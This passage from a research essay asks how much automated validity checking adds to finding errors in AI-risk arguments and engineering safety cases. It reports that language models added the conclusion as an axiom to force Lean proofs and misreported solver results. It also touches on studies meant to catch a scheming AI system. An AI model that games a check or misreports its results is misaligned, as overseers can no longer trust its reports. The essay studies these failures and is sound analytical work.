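| Chalmers's comparison with Turing | With help | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's single leap to superintelligence | With help | No | No |
| The six probabilities for power-seeking AI | Not caught | No | No |
| The Distraction Argument | Not caught | No | No |
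| The Argument from Human Frailty | With help | No | No |
| The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument | Not caught | No | No |

A validity check catches two of the 21 cases by form, catches ten with help and misses nine. The strict rule counts two cases as formal errors, or three if it includes the appeals to coherence theorems that don't defend the missing premise, and the lenient rule counts eleven. The share of formal errors therefore ranges from about a tenth to just over half, and it depends far more on how much a reader lets an author leave unstated than on what the prover does.

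Both clear formal errors are in arguments built on mathematical theorems. This makes sense, because the claims in a mathematical paper are precise enough for a reader to see when a proof does not establish them. Including one of the two errors depends on Guerzhoy's reading of the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. No one has criticized Gumbau Mezquita's error in print, but it still counts under the lenient test, because any step that fails the strict test does.

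The table omits three mistakes that a check would catch by their form, because they have no definite author and so no text to check. One is the popular claim that the containment theorem covers every complex AI system. The other two are inferring a probable catastrophe from the orthogonality thesis alone and making a forecast about real AI from the power-seeking theorems alone. All three may be common in conversation or news reports.

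This set of cases favours formal errors. The first twelve were found while looking for examples of equivocation, confusions of "some" and "all", circularity and misused theorems for the sections on those faults. They include every strict error and nine of the eleven lenient ones. The nine added cases contain no strict errors and two lenient ones. Neither proportion is an estimate for the whole literature, but the contrast shows how strongly the choice of cases affects the total.

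### What divides optimists from pessimists

Koçak and colleagues studied the disagreement using a much larger sample, 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026, but did not look for mistakes. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

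This gave 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared almost every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, 9,182 pairs in all, and labeled 82% of the pairs contradictory. They then searched for the premises on which the two speakers disagreed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement.

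| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining 4% or so of root disagreements are about definitions. In one pair, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed on seven points. Only three of these were roots: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

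The pattern was different in other debates. Forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions and human relationships, although that sample was too small to be sure. An earlier project in which opposing experts discussed existential risk for months also traced their differences mainly to disagreements about causes and forecasts.

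These numbers suggest that people on opposite sides mostly disagree about how AI will develop and what it will do, which logic can't settle. The small share for definitions suggests that few of these disputes begin with the meaning of a word. But the figures can't show how many arguments were valid. The models interpreted each speaker as trying to be coherent and added unstated premises to fit. About 76% of the conclusions needed at least one. This step would remove many formal errors, as does the software that repairs arguments before checking them. The method also had no category for faulty inferences, so it had to file disputes about whether one claim led to another under one of the five types.

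Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. Their review is evidence that the premises were extracted accurately, but not that the models were right in the later steps, when they classified each disagreement by type and identified which ones were roots.

### Biases in the tallies

Even if the sixteen objections in the first tally were a random sample, a count of zero wouldn't show that formal errors are rare. If 17% of all published objections identified a formal error, a random sample of sixteen would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The list also isn't a random sample. Grace wrote her outline of the basic case from conversations and reading, and a fair-minded critic who restates an argument tends to remove its obvious non sequiturs before looking for weaknesses, so the original texts could contain errors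 that her version doesn't.

Publication has a similar effect, because authors reread their drafts, and colleagues and reviewers point out steps that don't follow. Both tallies may therefore understate how often people make formal errors while working out an argument. Blog posts and interviews get less of this checking, but more of the argument goes unstated, so it is harder to tell whether a step is invalid or merely incomplete.

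Critics' incentives could bias the count in either direction. A philosopher gains little from writing a paper about a slip that the original author could correct in one sentence, but can write many papers disputing a doubtful premise in a famous argument. This would make formal errors look rarer than they are. Critics may also call something a fallacy when they really disagree about the facts, because the accusation is satisfying to make. This would inflate the lenient count.

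The cases in the second tally also overlap. Three come from a single paper about the singularity hypothesis, and several others are parts of one long argument about power-seeking. Only five of the 21 targets are arguments by sceptics, so readers can't use the table to judge which side reasons better.

Finally, only one coder classified the items. The most doubtful decisions are about whether an author has implied a bridging premise. For example, a coder who found no such premise in Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence would change that case from "no" to "yes" under the strict rule. If two people coded the original texts separately and then compared their answers, the results would better show how much the strict count depends on the coder.

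## What reviews of engineering safety arguments found

In safety engineering, two people separately read the original text of a set of safety cases, then compared their findings. Safety cases are arguments that engineers write for aircraft, railways, nuclear sites and other systems where a failure could kill people. Like most arguments about AI risk, they are largely in ordinary language and draw conclusions about what might go wrong. The review therefore provides the closest measured evidence on how often such arguments fail because of their logic.

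### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), collected eight public safety arguments and chose three that a reader could follow without specialist knowledge. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe so that more could fly at once. Another was a preliminary study of how to argue that all European airspace is safe. The third was about burying radioactive waste in a layer of clay in Switzerland expected to stay stable enough for at least ten million years.

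Two of the researchers marked any reasoning that looked faulty and noted why. They then agreed on which comments identified real fallacies. For the air traffic cases they read only the diagrams of the argument, which filled nine pages in one case and two in the other.

| Kind of fallacy | Aircraft separation | Nuclear waste | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
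| Ambiguous language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

An argument uses the wrong reasons if its premises have little to do with its claim. For example, the aircraft separation case claimed there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises were only that someone had specified various aspects of the training, but training can be specified in detail and still be bad. The fallacy of composition is to assume that a whole has some property because each of its parts does. The whole-airspace study argued that the airspace would be safe because each region would be, and ignored what happens when a controller hands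 an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

Both reviewers found the nuclear waste case the most convincing. One found no fallacies in it and the other found three, though they later agreed that one of the three was good reasoning. A remaining complaint was that a panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to study, and the case did not record which suggestions the panel had rejected or why.

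The two reviewers often found different problems. The first found 27 of the 45 fallacies and the second found 26, but they both found only eight of the same ones. In the aircraft separation case, each marked two ambiguous passages, but not the same two. That case also used one faulty inference 15 times. The first reviewer flagged a few instances and then ignored the rest, while the second flagged all 15.

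If the repeated inference counts once, the two reviewers found 31 different fallacies. The second reviewer found 12, including only five of the first reviewer's 24. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the fallacies in the texts, there were nearly 60 in total. This estimate is crude, partly because the reviewers may have disagreed about what was ambiguous without overlooking anything. But they probably missed quite a few.

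### Why a proof checker could miss them

Graydon looked for evidence that formalization would help with such errors, and found twenty papers on safety, security and similar arguments that proposed some kind of formalization. Eleven of these would translate all or part of an argument's content into deductive logic. Only one tried to show that the errors a machine could catch were a real problem, citing Greenwell and colleagues' review as evidence that logical fallacies are common.

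Graydon replied that the review would have to show that *formal* fallacies are common, and that none of the seven kinds it found is strictly formal. Suppose an engineer concludes that a program will meet its deadlines because someone has reviewed the code and the program has passed its tests. To formalize this, the engineer might write the rule

Reviewed ∧ TestsPassed → MeetsDeadlines.

A prover will accept the argument because it can't detect that neither premise is about speed. An engineer can write a hasty generalization or a fallacy of composition into a rule in the same way. Ambiguity can survive in the ordinary words that explain the symbols, as it did in the desert bank example. A prover can't identify which evidence is missing. A red herring doesn't affect the proof by itself, but an engineer might add a rule that makes the irrelevant premise seem to support the conclusion.

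This analysis is right if engineers supply the bridging premises themselves. If they translated only the steps as written, a prover would find countermodels to many of them, such as an airspace where each region is safe but aircraft collide at the boundaries. When an argument has the wrong reasons, the wrong conclusion, a hasty generalization or a fallacy of composition, its conclusion usually doesn't follow from its premises. Under lenient coding, as many as 25 of the 45 fallacies (56%) could therefore count as formal errors, close to the 11 of 21 (52%) in the AI cases.

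Graydon classified the seven kinds of fallacy, not the 45 passages, so the figure of zero is plausible under strict coding but not certain. A strict count would require checking the texts for bridging premises. The whole-airspace study, for instance, deliberately argued region by region, which comes close to stating the premise that safe regions make a safe whole.

### Rushby's case for checking

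Rushby, who works on formal verification, has argued for years that theorem provers should check safety cases. In *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), he asked how reliably a human reviewer would notice if a sound safety case were changed slightly so that its conclusion no longer followed. Theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in his own arguments that he had thought were beyond doubt. But he said he did not know whether flawed reasoning was a threat in real safety cases, and that the most important future task was to test experimentally whether formalization helps.

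Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds of doubt about a safety case. "Logic doubt" is about whether the conclusion follows from what we know, and "epistemic doubt" is about whether that knowledge is accurate and complete. He thinks software could largely remove logic doubt, letting human reviewers concentrate on epistemic doubt, which he considers the main challenge. He describes these proposals as speculative and recommends trying them out.

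Rushby gives a small example in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013). A short published argument claims that a control system is safe because its developers have dealt with three hazards. It estimates how likely two of the hazards are, and its last paragraph describes the standards to which the developers built the software. When Rushby began to translate the argument into logic, he noticed that the last paragraph had no clear connection to the rest. He suggests that a fuller version would say that the estimates assume software built to those standards. He found the gap while translating, so the example is better evidence for careful translation than for the validity check.

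In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby concedes part of Graydon's point. He accepts that the fallacies in the 2006 review don't correspond exactly to errors of logic, because the safety cases were not written as deductive arguments. But he argues that writing them deductively would make such fallacies rarer and easier to detect. This may be true, since an engineer who has to write down "if the training is specified, it is valid" might well notice that it is false. However, the benefit would come from the engineer noticing, and an engineer who didn't would end up with a valid argument and a false premise.

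Rushby also doubts that people are good at logic. He quotes an argument that many university students wrongly call valid: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. A prover would immediately find a countermodel in which the only flowers that fade quickly are not roses. This is good evidence that readers can miss formal errors, but it doesn't show that engineers make them in safety cases.

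The best-known failure of a safety case that Rushby cites involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that exploded in mid-air in 2006, killing everyone on board. Rushby describes the main fault in its safety case as a failure to disclose known hazards. This had little to do with logic, and a prover can't detect a hazard that is missing from its input. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat logical soundness as one of four perspectives on how much confidence a case deserves.

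### What zero in 45 allows

As with Grace's sixteen objections, a count of zero still leaves room for formal fallacies elsewhere. Let p be the share of fallacies in safety cases that are formal, and assume that each recorded fallacy is formal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding none is then (1 − p)⁴⁵. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 6.4%.

The 95% upper bound on the share is about 6%. Counting the repeated inference only once reduces the sample to 31 and raises the bound to about 9%.

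The independence assumption is doubtful because all the fallacies come from three documents, and authors tend to repeat their habits. If each document counts as one observation, the sample is only three. Finding no formal fallacies in three documents is compatible with up to 63% of safety cases containing one that reviewers like these would notice.

The calculation also depends on how easily reviewers notice formal fallacies and on Graydon's classification. If formal fallacies were half as easy to notice as the others, the 6% bound would become 12%. Graydon points out that nobody had established how well human reviewers spot formal fallacies in safety arguments. If a coder instead classified one of the 45 as formal, the bound would rise to about 10%.

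Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers to watch for. They left out strictly formal fallacies because they assumed these were unlikely to appear, since engineers could write a purely deductive argument in symbols and have a machine check it. The absence of formal fallacies from the list is therefore not additional evidence that they are rare.

Graydon proposed an experiment to measure the value of such checking. One group of volunteers would review a safety argument for informal fallacies only, and another would look for formal ones as well. The difference in time would show how much work a machine could save, and the experimenters could count the formal fallacies that people missed. Graydon also wanted to measure the drawbacks, such as the time needed to translate an argument and how many managers and engineers could still understand it.

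Greenwell and colleagues had planned trials in which students and engineers would search for fallacies with or without the new list. Later proposals have also put off testing. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues describe how software might detect six kinds of fallacy, including circular arguments and the fallacy of composition. To detect the fallacy of composition, the software would look for an argument that a system is safe because its parts are, then check for a premise about how the parts interact. This goes beyond a validity check, so an error it found would be "caught with help". They suggest running the method on the safety cases from the 2006 review, but leave that to future work.

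### Objections of other kinds

Safety cases can have problems other than fallacies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. For example, the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight is open to doubt if nobody has calibrated the battery monitor. The researchers searched two decades of publications and added their own safety arguments for drones, for a total of six safety arguments from ten papers.

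They sorted the defeaters into seven categories, only one of which is logical fallacies:

- **Logical fallacies:** the reasoning is flawed, as when someone concludes that a drone that receives a signal on the ground will receive one in the air.
- **Context:** conditions differ from those the engineers assumed, for instance because the wind is stronger.
- **Evidence:** the tests or data are inadequate, perhaps because nobody tested the drone in turbulence.
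- **Requirements:** the specification is wrong, incomplete or out of date.
- **Structure:** the design has a weakness, such as having no backup transmitter.
- **Adversaries:** someone deliberately jams the signal.
- **Uncertainty:** the engineers don't know enough, or chance intervenes.

A validity check could not catch most of these problems. But Gohar and colleagues don't report how many defeaters fell into each category, so one category in seven need not contain a seventh of the defeaters. They also had few public safety cases to work with and acknowledge that their categories overlap.

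Their category of logical fallacies has 18 subtypes, and a check might catch one of them by form, the confusion of necessary and sufficient conditions. Their example is the claim that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. If the reason is that every safe drone has such a system, the argument affirms the consequent. But an engineer could instead defend the claim with the false premise that every drone with the system is safe, which would make the argument valid. The example also doesn't show how often this error occurs in real safety arguments.

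### How far the comparison goes

Safety cases and AI risk arguments both usually leave premises unstated and aim to show that something is likely rather than certain, which matters for a validity check. Some of their mistakes are also similar. Arguing that a group of AI systems will be safe because each system is safe on its own ignores how the systems might interact, just as the whole-airspace study ignored how its regions might interact. Some AI developers now write safety cases too, and the one Barrett and colleagues sketched has much the same structure as the engineering examples.

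But engineering safety arguments and AI risk arguments also differ in ways that could affect how often formal errors occur. Engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams that show which claim supports which, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess. An essay on AI may spread one argument over fifty pages. That makes it easier for the writer to lose track of a premise, but it also gives a charitable reader more material to repair a gap.

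AI risk arguments also rely more on abstract theorems than engineering safety arguments do. Both clear formal errors among the 21 AI cases involved mathematical results about what is possible for all systems of some kind. Greenwell and colleagues left the "scope fallacy" off their list because they thought it unlikely to appear in safety arguments. Their sample may therefore provide little evidence about the arguments for which a validity check is most useful.

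Still, the two samples don't show that formal errors are more common in AI arguments. Two of the 21 AI cases were formal errors, and none of the 45 engineering fallacies were. If formal errors were equally common in both fields, and two of the 66 items were formal, both would be among the AI cases about one time in ten by chance. The AI sample was also biased toward formal errors.

A more fundamental difference between safety cases and arguments about superintelligence is in their premises. Rushby thinks classical logic suits safety cases because they should rest on agreed evidence about a designed object, so that reasonable people have to accept the conclusion if the argument is sound. He contrasts them with arguments about morality or aesthetics, where reasonable people can disagree. Engineers can often settle a disputed premise with another test. A superintelligence would also be a designed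 object, but nobody has built one to test.

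## How much a check would add in practice

A validity check is only worth running for the errors that people would otherwise miss. For the check to add anything, an error has to be formal, it has to survive the translation into symbols, and a careful reader has to have overlooked it. The gain is therefore a product,

G = f × k × m.

Here f is the share of errors that are formal, k is the chance that a formal error is still there after translation, and m is the chance that a careful reader would miss it. G is the share of all errors that the check adds to what the reader finds.

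Strictly, m should cover only the formal errors that remain after translation. A translator who doesn't notice a missing premise may supply it without thinking, so the errors that remain may be easier to spot than the rest. If so, multiplying separate averages would overstate the gain.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a set of arguments contains 100 errors, and let f be 10%, k be 60% and m be 50%. This value of f is close to the strict share in the tally of 21 cases. Ten of the errors are then formal, six of those survive translation, and the reader would have missed three of the six, so the check catches an additional 3% of all the errors.

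| What changes | f | k | m | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| Fewer formal errors | 5% | 60% | 50% | 1.5% |
| More formal errors | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Worse translation | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Better translation | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| A sharper reader | 10% | 60% | 20% | 1.2% |
| A less careful reader | 10% | 60% | 80% | 4.8% |

Neither k nor m can exceed 100%, so the gain cannot exceed f. If f is 10%, even a perfect translator working for a reader who misses every formal error would add only 10%.

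The 15% gain is hard to defend. It requires f to be about half, as under lenient coding. But nearly all the errors in the lenient count are there because a critic had already pointed them out in print, so readers as a group had not missed them. If f is 50% and m is 10%, the gain is back to 3%. However, a tally of published criticisms leaves out the errors that every critic missed, so if formal errors are unusually hard to see, their true share is higher than their share of the tally.

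There is little direct evidence about m. In the safety-case review by Greenwell and colleagues, each reviewer missed more than half of the fallacies that the other found, though none of those fallacies was strictly formal. *Know Your Limits*, by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, reports a more relevant test, in which two people judged whether statements followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements and agreed 81% of the time. At least one of them was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 9.5%, and it was higher if they sometimes made the same mistake.

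If two readers each miss half of 100 errors, independently of one another, the second finds 25 that the first missed, whereas the check finds three. A second reader costs much more than the check, but if only one is possible, the reader is the better purchase unless their time is very expensive.

### False alarms

The product doesn't account for good arguments that the check wrongly rejects. Suppose, again for illustration, that a set of texts contains 1,000 steps, of which 20 are formal errors. With the starting values above, the check finds 12 of these, including six that the reader would have missed. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 980 steps, it produces 196 false alarms, or about 33 for each error the reader would have missed. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would still leave about eight false alarms for each of those errors.

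A strict check can easily reject 20% of steps, because it rejects every inductive step, however strong. This happens if just one step in five is inductive and nobody has marked those steps in advance. Barrett and colleagues avoid this by holding inductive steps to a different standard, but someone then has to decide which steps are inductive, because authors seldom label them.

Deductive-looking steps cause false alarms too. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 inferences about contracts from an existing collection, using the standard a solver would apply. They moved 71 from "entailed" to "neutral", meaning that the statement neither follows from the contract nor contradicts it. In one example, the contract allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer would naturally conclude that the recipient may not use it for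 purposes outside the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause doesn't guarantee that it does.

Supplying background knowledge removes many false alarms. When Lalwani and colleagues ran their fallacy detector without it, the detector caught 88% of the fallacies in their main collection, but its precision of 52% implies that it also flagged about four-fifths of the valid sentences. With background knowledge, it flagged only about a quarter of the valid sentences and still caught most of the fallacies. But most of these fallacies came from quiz websites, where the mistake is meant to be obvious. In a published argument about AI, the added knowledge is more likely to be the point in dispute.

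### Does the error survive translation?

The best way to measure k is to translate arguments known to be invalid and count how many come out as proofs. An experiment in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) allows a rough estimate. The researchers asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 short logic problems into Lean and prove either the conclusion or its negation. In 69 of the 203 problems from their main source, neither the conclusion nor its negation follows from the premises. Each model tried every problem three times, so each model made 207 attempts at these 69.

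When each model wrote the translation and the proof together, GPT-5 "proved" something in 13 of the 207 attempts and DeepSeek-R1 in 12, so the gap in the argument remained about 94% of the time. The models generally reported failure rather than forcing a proof, even when a prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The true rate may be a little higher, since a few problems in the collection had contradictory premises or wrong labels.

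The result was worse when the model first finalized its translation and then wrote the proof in a separate step, under instructions not to change the axioms. GPT-5 produced a proof in 90 of the 207 attempts and DeepSeek-R1 in 55, so the gap remained only 57% and 73% of the time. Across all 303 problems, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Lean accepted these proofs because it does not reject circular arguments.

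In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. A simple comparison of the translation with the proof reveals the axiom GPT-5 added, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistake, which was already in the translation. A third model acting as judge also missed that mistake.

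These problems are only a few sentences long and state nearly all their premises. A translator would have to supply far more unstated premises for an essay on AI risk, so the 60% in the worked example may be too high.

Producing many translations can help. In *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote several translations of each logic question from a law school admission test. The system kept only the translations under which exactly one answer came out correct, then took a majority vote among them. With GPT-4 it answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% for the best earlier translation method. But the filter works because every question has exactly one right answer. Nobody can say in advance whether the conclusion of an argument about AI should follow, so producing several translations of one can at most provide a warning when they disagree.

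Lalwani and colleagues traced 100 of their system's wrong verdicts to the stage that caused them. Missing or wrongly added background knowledge caused 54, and mistakes in separating the premise from the conclusion caused 19. Mistakes in identifying the relevant properties and in writing the final formula caused 13 each, and the remaining case was a wrong label in the data.

Their examples suggest that whether the system catches a fallacy depends less on its type than on how much of the argument is stated. The system caught an appeal to novelty ("X has been around for years, Y is new, therefore Y is better") because nothing in the formula connected being new with being better. It missed an appeal to popularity, "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet", which never states its conclusion. The system translated this as "if someone is doing something, then someone is doing something", which is trivially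 true.

### Asking a language model directly

A language model can also judge an argument directly, without translation. On the main collection of Lalwani and colleagues, 96% of GPT-4o's direct verdicts were correct, against 78% for the translation system. On fallacies from news articles about climate change, translation did better, with 80% correct against 70%, mainly because GPT-4o on its own detected only 42% of the fallacies. GPT-4o may have memorized some of the answers in the main collection, since the quiz questions and their answers were on public websites. Both comparisons are also a little artificial because the valid sentences came from a separate collection about everyday scenes, so a model could partly tell them from the fallacies by subject.

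The contract study shows more clearly what a solver adds. Asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about 42% of the neutral statements as entailed. When the same model translated the text and a solver checked for entailment, the figure fell to about 8%. A strict reviewer would welcome the drop, although many of the extra rejections are the false alarms described above.

Wang and colleagues also asked models to work through the formal version themselves and report the result. The models often reported that a statement was entailed or contradicted when the actual solver returned "neutral". This happened in 15% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and in more than half for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding code that never ran lowers Qwen's figure to 29%. A language model's report that an argument passed a check therefore can't replace running the check.

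Direct judgement is attractive mainly because it can assess premises. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this on questions where nobody has access to the right answer but people can still make progress by arguing. Each item pairs a text that takes a position with an objection to it. Experts rate the objection on seven scales, including how central the point it attacks is to the position, how strongly it undermines that point, and whether its claims are correct.

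Cooper and colleagues include one position in which an "ought" is supposedly derived from an "is". The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie has this duty.

The argument is valid, so a prover would find no error in it. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, since the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Another objection is that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The experts rated that objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

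The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), now has 560 positions, 1,461 objections and 2,140 expert ratings. Its topics include AI risk, decision theory and philosophy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree, so the highest realistic score is about 85.

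*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents a broader measure, of which LMCA makes up 60%. Multiple-choice questions on decision theory make up another 20%. The remaining 20% tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. This consistency test is also a formal check, and it suits arguments built on probabilities better than a validity check does.

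Random guessing scores 0 on the index, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1). Scores had climbed at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, so newer models probably do better. But the largest component measures agreement with a small group of experts, one of whom rated nearly every objection. A model that matches their ratings could also share their blind spots.

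Models have also overrated other models' writing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the LMCA ratings. Before training, the model scored 29% of the machine-written objections that the expert considered nearly worthless at 0.9 or higher, compared with only 10% of equally weak human ones. After training, it scored none of them that high, and it had closed about half the gap to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking objections.

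The first comparison is slightly unfair to the base model, because other AI judges had helped select the machine-written objections, and this favoured objections that such judges overrate. The improvement carried over to reworded objections, so the model had not just memorised the original phrasing, but it may still rely on superficial cues that rewording doesn't remove.

A language model that judged premises, even unreliably, could catch more of the errors a reader misses than a perfect theorem prover could. In the worked example, 90 of the 100 errors are not formal, and a reader who catches half of them misses 45. A language model that caught one in ten of those would catch 4.5 more errors, compared with three for the validity check. The model would raise false alarms of its own, and its verdicts, unlike a proof, would not be guaranteed correct.

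### The case for checking anyway

The product counts only errors found, but a check may be worth running even when it finds none. As Rushby argued about safety cases, a proof lets reviewers concentrate on the premises. Running a prover on a finished formalization also takes little effort, even if producing the formalization takes a lot.

A failed proof can be useful too, if the software uses the countermodel to identify missing assumptions rather than just reporting that the argument is invalid. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make the conclusion follow, and show them to a lawyer. The lawyer then has a specific question to answer, such as whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. For an argument that AI systems will seek power, the question might be whether training tends to produce goals that power would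 help achieve.

Arguably, most of this benefit comes from reconstructing the argument rather than from running the prover. Writing out the premises in plain English makes them explicit, and the person doing it often notices the weak one. Rushby noticed the loose paragraph in the control-system argument before any prover had run.

The reply is mostly right, but people and models leave something out more often than it implies when no machine is checking. Many of the reconstructions that Ryu and colleagues got by simple prompting were invalid, and Müller and Cannon would have needed to add the premise about existential risk missing from their published list to pass a prover's check. But a prover accepts any premise that makes the argument valid, and the quickest fix is to add the conclusion as a premise, as GPT-5 did.

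An experiment could separate the two benefits. One group of reviewers would get only the original text, a second would also get a list of its premises, and a third would get the text with a list that its author had to complete to satisfy a prover. Only the difference in errors found between the second and third groups would be due to the check, and the product suggests that this difference would be small.

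### Arguments written by AI

The estimates so far come from arguments that people wrote, but AI systems are starting to do safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that AI systems' errors will be harder to spot than people's. One reason it gives is that training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Another is that AI systems may make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The paper cites convincing but false mathematical proofs by recent models, though it doesn't measure whether AI systems' errors are harder to spot.

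If they are right, m goes up. Raising it from 50% to 90% in the worked example increases the gain from 3% to 5.4%. AI systems can also produce more text than anyone has time to review. Cheap automatic checking makes the most sense for arguments that nobody reads, where m is 100% and the gain is 6%.

But k may fall at the same time. If the model that wrote a faulty argument, or a closely related model, translates it, the translation may fill the same gap in the same way. With k at 30% and m at 100%, the gain is 3% again. Using a different model for the translation, and comparing the axioms before and after the proof, would guard against some of this.

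The most a check could add is still f, which could rise or fall. Developers can automatically train a model against a prover, which should make its formal errors rarer, but no program can mark a premise about future AI systems as false. Disputed premises would then make up a larger share of the problems in AI-written arguments than in human ones. Arguments that rely heavily on new mathematics might be an exception, since both of the clear formal errors in the tally involved theorems.

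Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that appear only when someone combines many results. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new AI system isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of missing a schemer. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten miss a schemer, the chance is at least 10%. A prover would accept the first calculation because it follows from the assumption of independence. Formalizing it would at least list that assumption as a premise, so a reviewer could ask whether it is true.
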